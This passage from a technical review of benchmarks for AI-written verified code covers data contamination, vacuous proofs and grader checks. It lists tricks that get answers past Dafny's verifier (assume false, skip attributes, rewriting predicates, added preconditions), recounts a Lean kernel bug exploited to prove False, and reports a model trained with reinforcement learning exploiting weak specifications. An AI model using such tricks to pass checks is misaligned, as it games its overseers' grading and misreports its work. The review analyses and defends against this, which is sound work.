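Translation hides some of the overlap between benchmarks and training data. Bursuc and colleagues describe 6,174 of their tasks as new and unseen, but they wrote only the 186 BigNum tasks from scratch. The rest are known exercises or documented library functions translated into a formal language that lacked them. A model that has memorized the Python solution to an APPS problem can reuse the algorithm in Dafny or Lean, though it would still have to produce the proof.

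Xie and colleagues measured the overlap for VeriContest. They compared its files with 2.7 million public Rust files from a collection called The Stack, and counted how many runs of ten consecutive symbols also occur there:

| Part of the VeriContest problem | Average share of runs found in The Stack | Problems with more than half found |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.1% | 83 of 1,006 |
| Specification | 6.1% | 0 |
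| Proof | 0.7% | 0 |

So models could have copied code more easily than proofs. But the comparison detects only near-verbatim copies in one collection, and nobody outside the companies knows what the tested models were trained on. A model could also have learned the idea of a solution from a Python version or an explanation in English, which the comparison would not detect. The scores are stronger evidence that remembered solutions were not enough, since GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for nearly every problem but completed few of the proofs.

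Sosso and colleagues consider contamination in CLEVER, which was public well before the models they tested were released. Most of its problems have no public Lean proof that a model could have memorized. A model that had memorized the reference specifications would also have repeated their mistakes, but the agents rejected half of the specifications and usually gave a counterexample. This supports the audit's verdicts on the reference specifications. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that familiarity with HumanEval helped the agents write programs and specifications.

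A direct test for contamination needs a model that is old enough not to have seen the benchmark and strong enough for its score to be informative. Sosso and colleagues tried Qwen3-235B but gave up because it was too weak. To avoid adding to the contamination, they published digital fingerprints of the agents' proofs and specifications instead of the texts. Others can request the texts and check them against the fingerprints.

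### Specifications that contain the algorithm

A specification can also give away the answer within the task itself. Here is a shortened version of one of the two near-duplicate tasks about counting multiples:

```dafny
function CountDivisible(a: int, b: int, x: int): int
  requires 0 <= a <= b && x > 0
{
  if a == 0 then b / x + 1 else b / x - (a - 1) / x
}

method Count(a: int, b: int, x: int) returns (count: int)
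  requires 0 <= a <= b && x > 0
  ensures count == CountDivisible(a, b, x)
```

Solving this problem only requires finding the formula, which the specification already states. A model can write `count := CountDivisible(a, b, x);` and the postcondition follows immediately, so the proof shows only that the program's result matches the formula.

Thakur and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks for specifications that a model could copy as its implementation, so they wrote CLEVER's specifications in a form that a model cannot run. One CLEVER task concerns a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The specification defines the sequence by rules about which number belongs at which position. Lean cannot execute these rules, so a model has to write its own algorithm instead of copying a formula. GPT-5 solved the task with a function that keeps track of four consecutive values,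 and it proved by induction that they always obey the rules.

Dafny's `ghost` keyword has a similar effect because it restricts a function to specifications and proofs. Bursuc and colleagues used it in the BigNum tasks, but the function above lacks it. In Verus, such a helper is normally a `spec fn`, so the shortcut is unavailable. This may account for some of Dafny's lead on the APPS problems, where the tested models together solved 83.0% in Dafny and 38.8% in Verus. Nobody seems to have counted how many Dafny tasks allow the shortcut.

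Bursuc and colleagues admit that some leakage is unavoidable, since a precise description of a result often suggests a way to compute it. They leave it to specification writers to limit this. For VeriContest, reviewers checked each specification for details specific to one implementation.

### Which version a score refers to

Repairing a benchmark makes old and new scores harder to compare. *WybeCoder* corrects impossible specifications in its version of CLEVER but leaves VERINA's in place so that its VERINA results stay comparable with earlier ones. CLEVER's developers are adding the corrections from Sosso and colleagues to their next release. Scores on that release will not be comparable with the 2025 result of one problem solved out of 161, even for the same models.

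Verifiers also change between releases. A newer release may prove more by itself or reject a file that an older one accepted. Bursuc and colleagues used Dafny 4.11.0, a Verus release from August 2025 and a pre-release of Lean 4.23.0. Miranda and colleagues used Lean 4.22.0, and Sosso and colleagues used 4.24.0. All 250 specifications from Breen and colleagues load without errors in Dafny 4.11.0, but 49 produce warnings under its default settings and pass the check only because it allows warnings.

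One name can also refer to several sets of tasks. "CLEVER" may mean the original benchmark with its specification stage, the 161 vericoding tasks that Bursuc and colleagues made from it, or *WybeCoder*'s translation for programs with loops. VeriContest has a 300-problem version called Lite, on which scores differ from those on the full benchmark by up to 2.9 percentage points, more than some of the gaps between leading models. Scores are comparable only if they are reported with the benchmark's release, the subset and the verifier's version. Miranda and colleagues make this easier by providing a single command that fetches a numbered release of VeriBench.

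## Accepted proofs that establish little

Dafny accepts a file when it can prove every obligation that the file creates. Without a postcondition, only the built-in ones remain, such as array bounds and termination. This version of `Largest` has no array accesses or loops, so it passes:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny correctly reports no errors, because nothing in the file specifies what `m` should be. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning that the verifier accepts it but it establishes little or nothing about the intended behaviour. A benchmark that checked only whether the verifier accepts a file would count this one as a success.

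### Ways past the verifier

| What goes wrong | On the largest-element task | Usual guard |
|---|---|---|
| The answer switches checking off | The body begins with `assume false` | Reject files that contain banned constructs |
| The answer alters the specification | The membership postcondition is gone | Lock the specification, or compare it with the original |
| There is no postcondition | The version above | Require at least one |
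| The postcondition is too weak | `ensures m >= 0` | Run it on wrong outputs, or have an expert read it |

An `assume` statement makes Dafny accept a claim without proof from that line on. After `assume false`, which is a contradiction, Dafny can prove every remaining obligation in the method. Other constructs have a similar effect. `{:verify false}` makes Dafny skip a method, `{:axiom}` marks a claim as true without proof, and `{:extern}` marks a declaration implemented outside the file, where Dafny cannot check it. Programmers need these constructs for unfinished work and for calling code in other languages, so the grader has to ban them.

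Breen and colleagues put each answer from their AxDafny system through four checks:

1. Every original `requires` and `ensures` clause must still be in the file.
2. A text search must find none of the four constructs above.
3. Dafny must verify the file.
4. A language model reads the file for tricks that the other checks miss.

One such trick is to change a definition that the clauses depend on. If the postcondition is `ensures IsLargest(a, m)`, a model can leave that line unchanged and rewrite the predicate `IsLargest` so that it is always true.

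The clause comparison allows new clauses because helper methods and lemmas need their own. As Breen and colleagues describe it, the comparison would also let a model add a precondition to the main method. If the model adds `requires a.Length == 1`, for example, returning `a[0]` is a correct answer. Only the reviewing model could detect the added precondition. The stricter rule that Ma and colleagues used on DafnyBench prevents this by also forbidding added clauses.

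Bursuc and colleagues avoid most of these problems by accepting only the contents of the holes. When they read a sample of successful answers, they found no cheating beyond the kinds their automatic checks already caught. Some of the Dafny answers were trivial, but only where a weak specification allowed it.

Lean's `#print axioms` command is a more reliable check than a text search because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. Most finished proofs use no axioms beyond the standard three, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A leftover `sorry` or any axiom the model invented shows up as an extra entry.

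A grader should allow all three standard axioms even if the reference proof uses fewer. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a web page about the site's own Lean files, gives an example with a one-line theorem about even numbers. For the same file, Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three, because the newer release finds a different library proof for one step. A grader that required the old list would reject a sound proof after the upgrade.

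### An audit in three parts

In November 2026 Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argued that a single "verified" percentage mixes three properties:

- **Acceptance:** the verifier reports no errors.
- **Binding:** at least one postcondition refers to the specification.
- **Fidelity:** the specification matches what the user asked for.

They check binding only for accepted answers, and fidelity only for answers that pass the binding check.

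The binding check is meant for systems that write two Dafny files, one with the specification's predicates and functions and one with the code. Suppose a method `M` has the postconditions `E₁` to `Eₙ`. `Preds(S)` is the set of predicates and functions defined in the specification `S`, and `Ids(Eᵢ)` is the set of names that occur in postcondition `Eᵢ`. The method passes if:

```text
n ≥ 1  and  there are an i and a p in Preds(S) such that p is in Ids(Eᵢ)
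```

A method passes the check if at least one of its postconditions mentions something that the specification defines. Its other postconditions need not refer to the specification. The condition `n ≥ 1` is redundant, but it makes clear that a method without postconditions fails. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only reads the program's syntax and never calls the solver.

The version of `Largest` without postconditions fails this check. The next version passes, although it also returns 0 for every array. It follows an example that Vempaty and colleagues give:

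```dafny
predicate IsLargest(a: array<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures IsLargest(a, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

For an array holding 5, 3 and 7, the method returns 0, and the postcondition is true because 0 is at least 0. The predicate has a reassuring name but does not refer to the array's contents. It is also too strong, because it rejects the right answer for an array of negative numbers. Running it on a few wrong outputs, as VeriContest's Post2Exe does, would quickly show that it accepts wrong answers.

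The check also rejects some good answers. The complete `Largest` from the start of this reference fails because it states its two postconditions directly, without a named predicate. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the check as a test of structure, which cannot show that a postcondition is meaningless.

### A pipeline with almost nothing to prove

Vempaty and colleagues first applied the audit to a system from January 2025. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025) describes this system, a chatbot that writes Python by way of Dafny. The user, who never sees any Dafny, asks for a program in plain language. The model writes a Dafny specification and describes it in English, and the user corrects the description until it is right. The model then writes code and hints until Dafny accepts them, and a compiler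 turns the result into Python.

The English description matters because a verifier can lead a model to write the wrong specification. In a demonstration, the request concerned a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, with a deliberate typo of `n-4` instead of `n-3`. This made the value at position 3 depend on a value at position −1, which doesn't exist. The model apparently got around this by inventing a starting value for position 3, and the file verified. The description included the extra value, and the user then corrected the typo.

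Li and colleagues tested the chatbot, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on HumanEval's 164 exercises. It produced a verified program for 144 of them, and 127 of those programs (77% of the exercises) passed all the tests. When the same model wrote Python directly, it passed the tests on 86% of the exercises. Of the 17 verified programs that failed, only about half had a wrong algorithm. The others failed because the request was ambiguous or because Dafny's data types did not match Python's.

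Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt this system with Claude Opus 4.7 and sampled ten answers per problem on HumanEval and two larger sets of similar problems. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts and, for HumanEval, uses an extended test set called HumanEval+.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
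| Accepted answers with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted answers that pass the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted answers that pass the tests | 78% | 65% | 60% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted answers had no postcondition. Another 3.4% had one that referred to no predicate or function from the specification. Vempaty and colleagues emphasize the roughly fortyfold gap between acceptance and binding, but that figure depends partly on a naming convention. The share without any postcondition is stronger evidence, because in those cases Dafny had no statement about the result to prove.

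Most of the programs were nevertheless correct, but Dafny's acceptance did little to distinguish them from the incorrect ones. Dafny accepted nearly every program, including hundreds of HumanEval answers that failed the extended tests.

The likely cause is the prompt. The rebuilt system uses, verbatim, an example printed in Li and colleagues' paper for the model to imitate. The example has a method with a comment but no body or postcondition, followed by a `Main` method with test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes an `expect` statement is true during verification and checks it only when the program runs. Opus 4.7 copied this pattern. The Rust experiment below shows that it can write specifications when a system requires them, but Vempaty and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the prompt. The original system also wrote at least some real postconditions, since the running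 example in Li and colleagues' paper has one.

Answers with a postcondition passed the tests less often than answers without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other two sets. The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so more often on harder problems, so these gaps don't show that writing specifications makes code worse.

### Specifications that miss the requirement

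The second experiment also used Claude Opus 4.7, this time with VCG, a system that Vempaty and colleagues built themselves. VCG splits a problem into components, and separate agents write each component's specification, code and proof. Each component must pass both Dafny and the binding check. In the Rust version, VCG translates every component from verified Dafny, so no unverified code connects them.

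An answer counts as fully verified if all its components pass. Vempaty and colleagues then ran the fully verified answers on hidden tests:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed the tests | 124 | 229 |
| Share of fully verified answers that failed | 11.48% | 14.82% |

MBPP-Rust is a Rust version of a set of basic Python exercises. When a proved program gives a wrong answer, a weak specification is the obvious explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues list other possible ones: the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, mistakes in the tests, and limits on time or memory. They do not say how many failures each cause explains. Resource limits could matter a lot, since they caused every test failure among the verified programs that Breen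 and colleagues ran.

Hidden tests can also miss a weak specification, as VeriContest's LeetCode 34 showed. Vempaty and colleagues therefore checked the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest answers that were fully verified and had passed the tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed VeriContest's checks on both the precondition and the postcondition, so the other 59% had accepted proofs of specifications that failed at least one check. Some of these rejections may be unfair, but the 59% is a much worse result than the 14.82% and still measures fidelity more directly.

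All the main results come from one model family, so other models might behave differently. Vempaty and colleagues recommend reporting a check on binding or fidelity, preferably both, alongside verifier acceptance. These checks matter most when the model writes the specification. DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmark supply the specification with each task, so a model cannot leave out the postcondition, and a weak postcondition is the benchmark builders' mistake.

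### A bug in Lean's kernel

Everything so far assumes that the verifier works. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof on 28 July to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after his report.

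The bug involved nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. The rewriting dropped any type parameter that the type's values never used, so the kernel never checked the term supplied for it. An attacker could derive `False` by supplying an invalid term there. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have rejected the term, so the attacker had to use metaprogramming, meaning Lean code that constructs definitions and sends them directly to the kernel.

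The usual defence against a faulty kernel is to export the proof and check it again with a separately written kernel. This had worked against a bug that Lean's developers fixed a week earlier, on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes, Patrick Hulin found that bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Exporting the proof did not stop the Collatz bug, and Kumar's proof also passed a version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, because that version had an unrelated bug. The proof was built so that the part Lean's kernel skipped was one that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, but users with an older copy had no protection.

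In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through, and that storing whole proofs for a second checker uses a great deal of memory. De Moura's account, published two days later, describes something close to a counterexample. An OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The system was deliberately searching for mistakes, so Paulson's point may still hold for proofs that people rely on.

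Lean has since made second checks easier. The command `lake check` exports a project and re-checks it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A stricter mode adds four other kernels. One of them, con-leche, is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it is consistent, so it should never accept a proof of `False`. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision. The argument is slightly circular because the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, but a Rust translation with its own proof of correctness reduces that risk.

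### How likely a checker bug is to affect scores

A second kernel cannot tell whether a theorem is the right one. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, suggests four questions to ask about AI-written proofs:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
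4. Does a second kernel agree?

The post's example for the first question is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and `0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3`. Lean compiles the statement, though nobody could prove it. A real case is the 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did.

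In a benchmark with locked specifications, the builders have to answer the first question, and the grader can check the other three automatically. For example, Lean's leaderboard for hard mathematical problems re-checks every submitted solution with a tool called comparator.

Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. This is a small sample from one website, but here too the errors were in the statements rather than the kernels.

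Checker bugs have probably had little or no effect on the Lean scores reported so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), the Lean developer who supervised con-leche, acknowledges a brief surge of kernel bugs in 2026 but says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless explicitly asked to. Faulty specifications are far more common, as the audits of the vericoding benchmark and CLEVER showed. There is less evidence about checker bugs in Dafny and Verus, which do not normally produce a proof that a second program could re-check.

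The risk could grow if developers train models to get proofs accepted, because an exploit would earn the same reward as a real proof. The model that Tan trained on Dafny tasks had already learned to exploit weak specifications. A working kernel exploit would be easy to notice, since it would also "solve" impossible tasks. An accepted solution to CLEVER's problem 123, which in effect requires a proof of the Collatz conjecture, would be a good warning sign.

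## How attempts, feedback and tools change the score

A benchmark score depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in several ways on the same 200 VeriContest problems. For each problem, the model received a Rust program with its specification and had to add the Verus proof. It solved 10.5% of the problems with one answer per problem and 20.5% with ten separate answers per problem. When it could revise a failed proof up to ten times using Verus's error messages, it solved 48.5%.

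### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability `p` of solving a problem in one attempt, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of `k` attempts succeeds is:

```text
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With `p` = 0.105 and `k` = 10, this gives 1 − 0.895^10, or about 67%. GPT-5.5 solved less than a third of that.

The calculation is wrong because it gives every problem the same `p`. A model finds some problems easy and others close to impossible, so if its first attempt at a problem fails, the next probably will too. For example, a model might have no chance of solving 80 out of 100 problems and an even chance on each attempt at the other 20. With one attempt per problem, it would solve 10 on average. With ten, it would solve an average of 20 × (1 − 0.5^10), which is just under 20, and further attempts would add almost nothing. Real problems don't divide this neatly,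 but the result is close to what GPT-5.5 achieved.

The number of attempts can also change the ranking. With one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6.5% of the same problems, well behind GPT-5.5. With ten, it solved 21.5% and moved ahead by only two problems.

Extra attempts are more useful with a verifier than in ordinary programming, where someone has to work out which of ten different programs is right. The verifier identifies the programs that meet the specification, so a user could get the ten-attempt score in practice by running ten attempts.

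### Error messages

GPT-5.5 gained more from early rounds of repair than from later ones. Its score rose by 7 points between the first and second rounds, but by only 1.5 points between the ninth and tenth. Weaker models gained little or nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash was still at 2.5% after ten rounds, below the 3.5% it reached with ten separate answers.

Many of the failed single answers had faults that feedback can correct. Syntax errors were the most common failure for every model Xie and colleagues tested. Another 36% of GPT-5.5's failures on the full benchmark came from changing the specification or code, which the task forbids. Bursuc and colleagues used a procedure that accepts only the contents of marked holes, which would have prevented most of these changes.

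### Counting several models together

A model union counts a problem as solved if any model in a group solves it, so it also scores repeated attempts, but by different models. It raises the score most when the models fail on different problems. In Tan's breakdown of the vericoding benchmark, the union scores 93.2% on the Dafny version of HumanEval, 20 points above the best single model. On the BigNum tasks in Lean, the union and the best single model, GPT-5, both score 12.9%, so the other eight models solved nothing that GPT-5 missed.

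Adding a model to a union, which counts a task as solved if any of its models solves it, can raise the score but never lower it. Unions are therefore hard to compare unless they include the same number of models with the same number of attempts. A union also costs as much as running all its models on every task, unless the cheaper models go first and the expensive ones try only the tasks still unsolved.

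### Search tools and smaller subproblems

Tan compared several procedures using one model, GPT-5.3 Codex, on 26 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark that a simpler baseline had failed to solve. The tools could search Lean's library and show which goals remained unproved.

| Procedure | Solved, of 26 | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, then up to five repairs | 12 | $1.57 |
| The same, with tools | 6 | Not recorded |
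| Splitting the proof into smaller claims, with tools | 17 | $2.56 |
| Splitting the proof, with an agent that judges progress | 18 | $7.37 |

With access to tools, the model solved half as many tasks, and on VERINA its score also fell, from 117 to 109 of 187 tasks. Tan attributes this to tools giving the model more ways to waste effort unless something controls when it uses them. But the runs with tools made fewer than half as many model calls as the runs without them, so the tools themselves may not have caused the drops. Yao's agents did much better once they could search the library, but other settings changed at the same time.

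A version that split each proof into smaller claims once, without a strong repair loop, solved 7 tasks, and adding repair raised this to 14. The cost per solved task rises steeply once the easier tasks are solved. Tan's full system solved 7 of the 42 VERINA tasks that simpler procedures had left unsolved, at $42.70 per solved task.

### Proving all of VeriContest in Lean

GPT-5.5 proved about 14% of the problems in the full VeriContest benchmark when it gave a single answer to each. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent, had proved all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. They work for Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust code for customers, and built Rust-Prover, the tool they were testing.

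Rust-Prover converts each problem into Lean and proves it there. The paper's example is LeetCode 7, which asks for the digits of a 32-bit integer in reverse order, or 0 if the reversed number does not fit in 32 bits. The Rust program keeps the remaining digits in `cur` and the result so far in `res`. Each pass of its loop moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`.

**Restating the specification.** Rust-Prover needs the Verus specification in its own notation. An automatic converter handled 768 of the specifications, and agents wrote the other 239. For LeetCode 7, the specification defines the right answer through a recursive function. In simplified form, for numbers that are not negative, it is:

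```text
helper(x, acc) = acc                     if x = 0
               = 0                       if next > 2147483647
               = helper(x div 10, next)  otherwise

where next = 10 * acc + (x mod 10)
```

Modified versions of the tools Charon and Aeneas translate the Rust program into Lean functions. The loop becomes a recursive function. Every arithmetic operation returns either a value or a failure, so an overflow that would stop the Rust program becomes a failure in Lean.

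**Forming the theorem.** The restated specification is itself a small program, `reverse_main_spec`. It runs the reversal, compares the output with the right answer, and returns an error if they differ. The theorem, without its two assumptions about the range of `x`, is:

```lean
theorem reverse_main_spec_correct (x : I32) :
    ∃ r, reverse_main_spec x = ok r
```

This states that `reverse_main_spec` always returns a result, which means the reversal never overflows or gives a wrong answer. A postcondition with a "for all" or "there exists" gets its own theorem, so the 1,007 problems produced 1,325 theorems.

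A fixed sequence of Lean tactics ran on each theorem first, and an agent then attempted the theorems left unproved. The agent had three hours and up to 40 official checks per theorem, and between checks it could run Lean on scratch copies any number of times. It could not change the program or the theorem, and the official check allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

For LeetCode 7, most of the proof concerns the loop. Opus 5.5 used the invariant that `cur` and `res` are never negative and that `helper(cur, res)` equals the right answer. With the input 123, the values are:

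| Passes completed | `cur` | `res` | `helper(cur, res)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 0 | 321 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 321 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 | 321 |
| 3 | 0 | 321 | 321 |

Each pass does the same work as one step of `helper`, so the last column never changes. When `cur` reaches 0, `helper` returns its second argument, so `res` must be the right answer. If the next digit would make the result too large, the program and `helper` both give 0.

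Opus 5.5 finished this proof in about two minutes, using three official checks and about 150 lines of Lean. VeriContest's Verus proof uses nearly the same invariant, but the agent had no access to that proof during the run.

The whole run took about 35 hours with three agents working in parallel, and cost $1,792. The median theorem took 3.4 minutes and $1.20. The official check accepted 944 proofs (71%) on the first submission, and no theorem needed more than seven checks. The 71% can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 14%, because the agent could test and correct a proof privately before submitting it.

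### Why the score rose from 14% to 100%

The two results differ in the model, the proof language, the feedback and the budget. Serbanuta and colleagues partly separated these factors by running Opus 5.5 on VeriContest's original Verus task. They chose the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed ten attempts, giving the model Verus's error messages but none of Rust-Prover's tools. The table shows this test alongside the repair test on GPT-5.5.

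| Model and problems, all in Verus | First answer | After about ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 200 representative problems | 10.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 50 problems with the longest proofs | 36% | 98% |

Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems in Verus, so the switch to Lean explains little of the rise. Feedback explains a lot of it, since the first answers succeeded on only 18 problems. The model also matters, since GPT-5.5 received similar feedback and still failed on more than half of its problems, which were probably easier on average. Even the Lean run never came near 40 checks, so most of the larger budget went unused.

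Memorization could have raised the Verus result, because VeriContest's reference proofs had been public since May 2026 and Opus 5.5 is newer than that. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before Asymptotic's run, so Opus 5.5 could not have copied one, although it might have reused an invariant from a memorized Verus proof.

### Whether the Lean theorems match the original problems

Lean's kernel checks each proof, but it doesn't check the earlier steps of restating the specification and translating the program. A mistake in either step could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so both are part of the trusted base.

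Serbanuta and colleagues ran the restated specifications on VeriContest's correct and wrong outputs, and 658 passed. The tests were inconclusive for the other 349. The paper reports that an agent compared these with the Verus originals, though for 178 of them it describes reviewing only a sample of 40. The reviews found no wrong or weakened specifications, which is encouraging, but expert review had missed dozens of errors in VeriContest's original specifications.

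To check the translated programs, the team ran 105 of them in Lean on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. It did not test the other 900 or so this way. For 27 problems, the team had to change the code or a specification's helper function before the translation would work, for example by replacing text with lists of bytes. It tested or reviewed each change, but the theorems for those problems are about slightly different versions of the originals.

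### Cheaper models and cost per proof

Serbanuta and colleagues also tested nine models on ten of the theorems, at five levels of reasoning effort. Each model had one run per theorem at each level, with up to ten official checks. The costs are averages per proved theorem.

| Model | Proved at lowest effort | Proved at highest effort | Cost at lowest effort | Cost at highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
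| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.59 | $7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.20 | $3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.95 | $2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.44 | $1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $2.38 | $2.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.39 | $0.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $1.20 | $1.32 |
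| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | – | $0.22 |

Most of these models proved nearly all the theorems, so the test distinguishes them more by price than by ability. Higher reasoning settings mainly raised the cost, except for GPT-6 Luna, which proved nothing at its two lowest settings. Ten theorems are too few to rank the leading models. In a further test on the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest, Sonnet 5.5 proved all 50 at its lowest setting for $118.

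The team then repeated the whole benchmark with GPT-6 Luna trying every theorem first and Opus 5.5 attempting only those Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, about a third of the original run's, but the true cost is somewhat higher because 348 of Luna's 2,198 sessions have no cost record. The median proof took 32 minutes, compared with three in the original run. Unlike the agents in the first run, these agents could not consult the proofs of other theorems, so such access was not essential.

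Haiku 5.5 later tried the ten most expensive theorems from this second run. It proved all ten at its two highest settings, but at the lowest it gave up on each within about two minutes and spent $0.15 in total. A low score can mean that a model stopped early on problems it could solve.

The totals of $1,792 and $643 cover only proving, not building Rust-Prover or having agents restate 239 specifications.

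### Training on synthetic verified programs

Training a model on verified code can also raise its score, but very little such code exists, so the *ATLAS* project had language models write it. The project started with about 12,800 contest problems that came with Python solutions and tests. For each problem, a model wrote a Dafny specification, then code to meet it and a proof that the code did. This produced 2,751 verified programs. The success rate was 47% on easy problems and about 20% on the hardest.

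The researchers noticed that specifications tended to get weaker as the model corrected errors, so they had Dafny check each specification against the correct answers from the tests and against deliberately wrong ones.

Each program yielded about seven training examples, for a total of about 19,000. The tasks included writing the code for a given specification and repairing a failed attempt. Training Qwen 2.5 Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on these examples raised its score on dafny-synthesis from 15.8% to 65.8% with five attempts. Without the checks for weak specifications, the trained model reached only 58.4%.

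On DafnyBench, the *ATLAS* model's score rose from 32.4% to 56.9% with ten attempts. Among the programs that need hints, it rose from at least 8% to at least 41%. The first attempt already scored 55.8%, so the other nine added only 1.1 points. Claude 3 Opus scored slightly lower on its first attempt but gained 14 points from further attempts with error messages. *ATLAS* suggests that the small size of its model may have been the limiting factor.

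### Training on the verifier's feedback

Reinforcement learning needs no example solutions. The model writes several answers to each task, the verifier grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In the method that Tan used, an answer counts as good or bad only relative to the other answers to the same task. If all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that task. With `K` answers and a success probability of `p`, the chance of getting a mixture of successes and failures is:

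```text
1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
```

If a model has a 10% chance of being correct on each of eight independent answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 57%. If the chance per answer is 1%, this falls to under 8%. A model that can hardly prove anything therefore learns very slowly from a pass-or-fail grade.

Tan first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Dafny tasks made from APPS. Its average reward on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but this overstates the pass rate because code that compiled without verifying also earned a tenth of the full reward. The model had also learned to exploit weak specifications, which inflated the result further.

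Tan removed tasks with weak or revealing specifications, leaving 1,149. The same 7-billion-parameter model scored only 9.7% after training on these. A 30-billion-parameter model, which could see Dafny's error messages and had four attempts per task, scored 31.1% after training. Tan's abstract presents this as a rise, but the two figures come from different models and measures. The fairer comparison is with the larger model before training, which solved 5.4% of the tasks within four attempts.

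Even this model learned little about fixing its failed attempts. Of 90 successful runs that Tan logged on unseen tasks, 87 succeeded at the first attempt. When an attempt failed during training, the model often replaced its code with almost nothing. Like the *ATLAS* model, it improved mainly in its first answers, while the large commercial models gained much of their score by revising their answers.

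Ma and colleagues tried to make failed attempts more useful by giving them partial credit. Their reward measures the share of a task's proof obligations that the answer meets. If only the two postconditions of `Largest` counted, an attempt that proved one of them would score a half instead of zero. The set of obligations is fixed in advance, so a model cannot earn credit by adding trivial ones. A complete proof earns a bonus of two points. An answer that changes the specification scores below any honest attempt, and one that assumes what it should prove scores below giving no answer.

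They tested this on the version of DafnyBench in which the model writes both code and proof:

| Training | Unseen tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 88.7% |
| Partial credit, with a second model trained to fill in hints | 93.5% |

The models also improved on Verus tasks, although the training included no Verus code. Partial credit improved the score far more than the pass-or-fail reward did, even though this model started at 66.1% and would often have produced both successes and failures. The penalties protect the specifications as written, but they cannot strengthen a weak one. More than half of DafnyBench's programs failed the single-answer test by Zeng and colleagues, so some of the 93.5% may be programs that verify without doing what the original did.

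## Verifying code in real projects

Most benchmark problems stand alone, with one function, its specification and perhaps a few helpers. A function in a real project depends on definitions in other files, relies on lemmas that someone else proved, and shares data with other functions. Suppose that a Dafny program keeps a list of scores and also stores the best one, so that it does not have to search the list every time:

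```dafny
class Scores {
  var items: seq<int>
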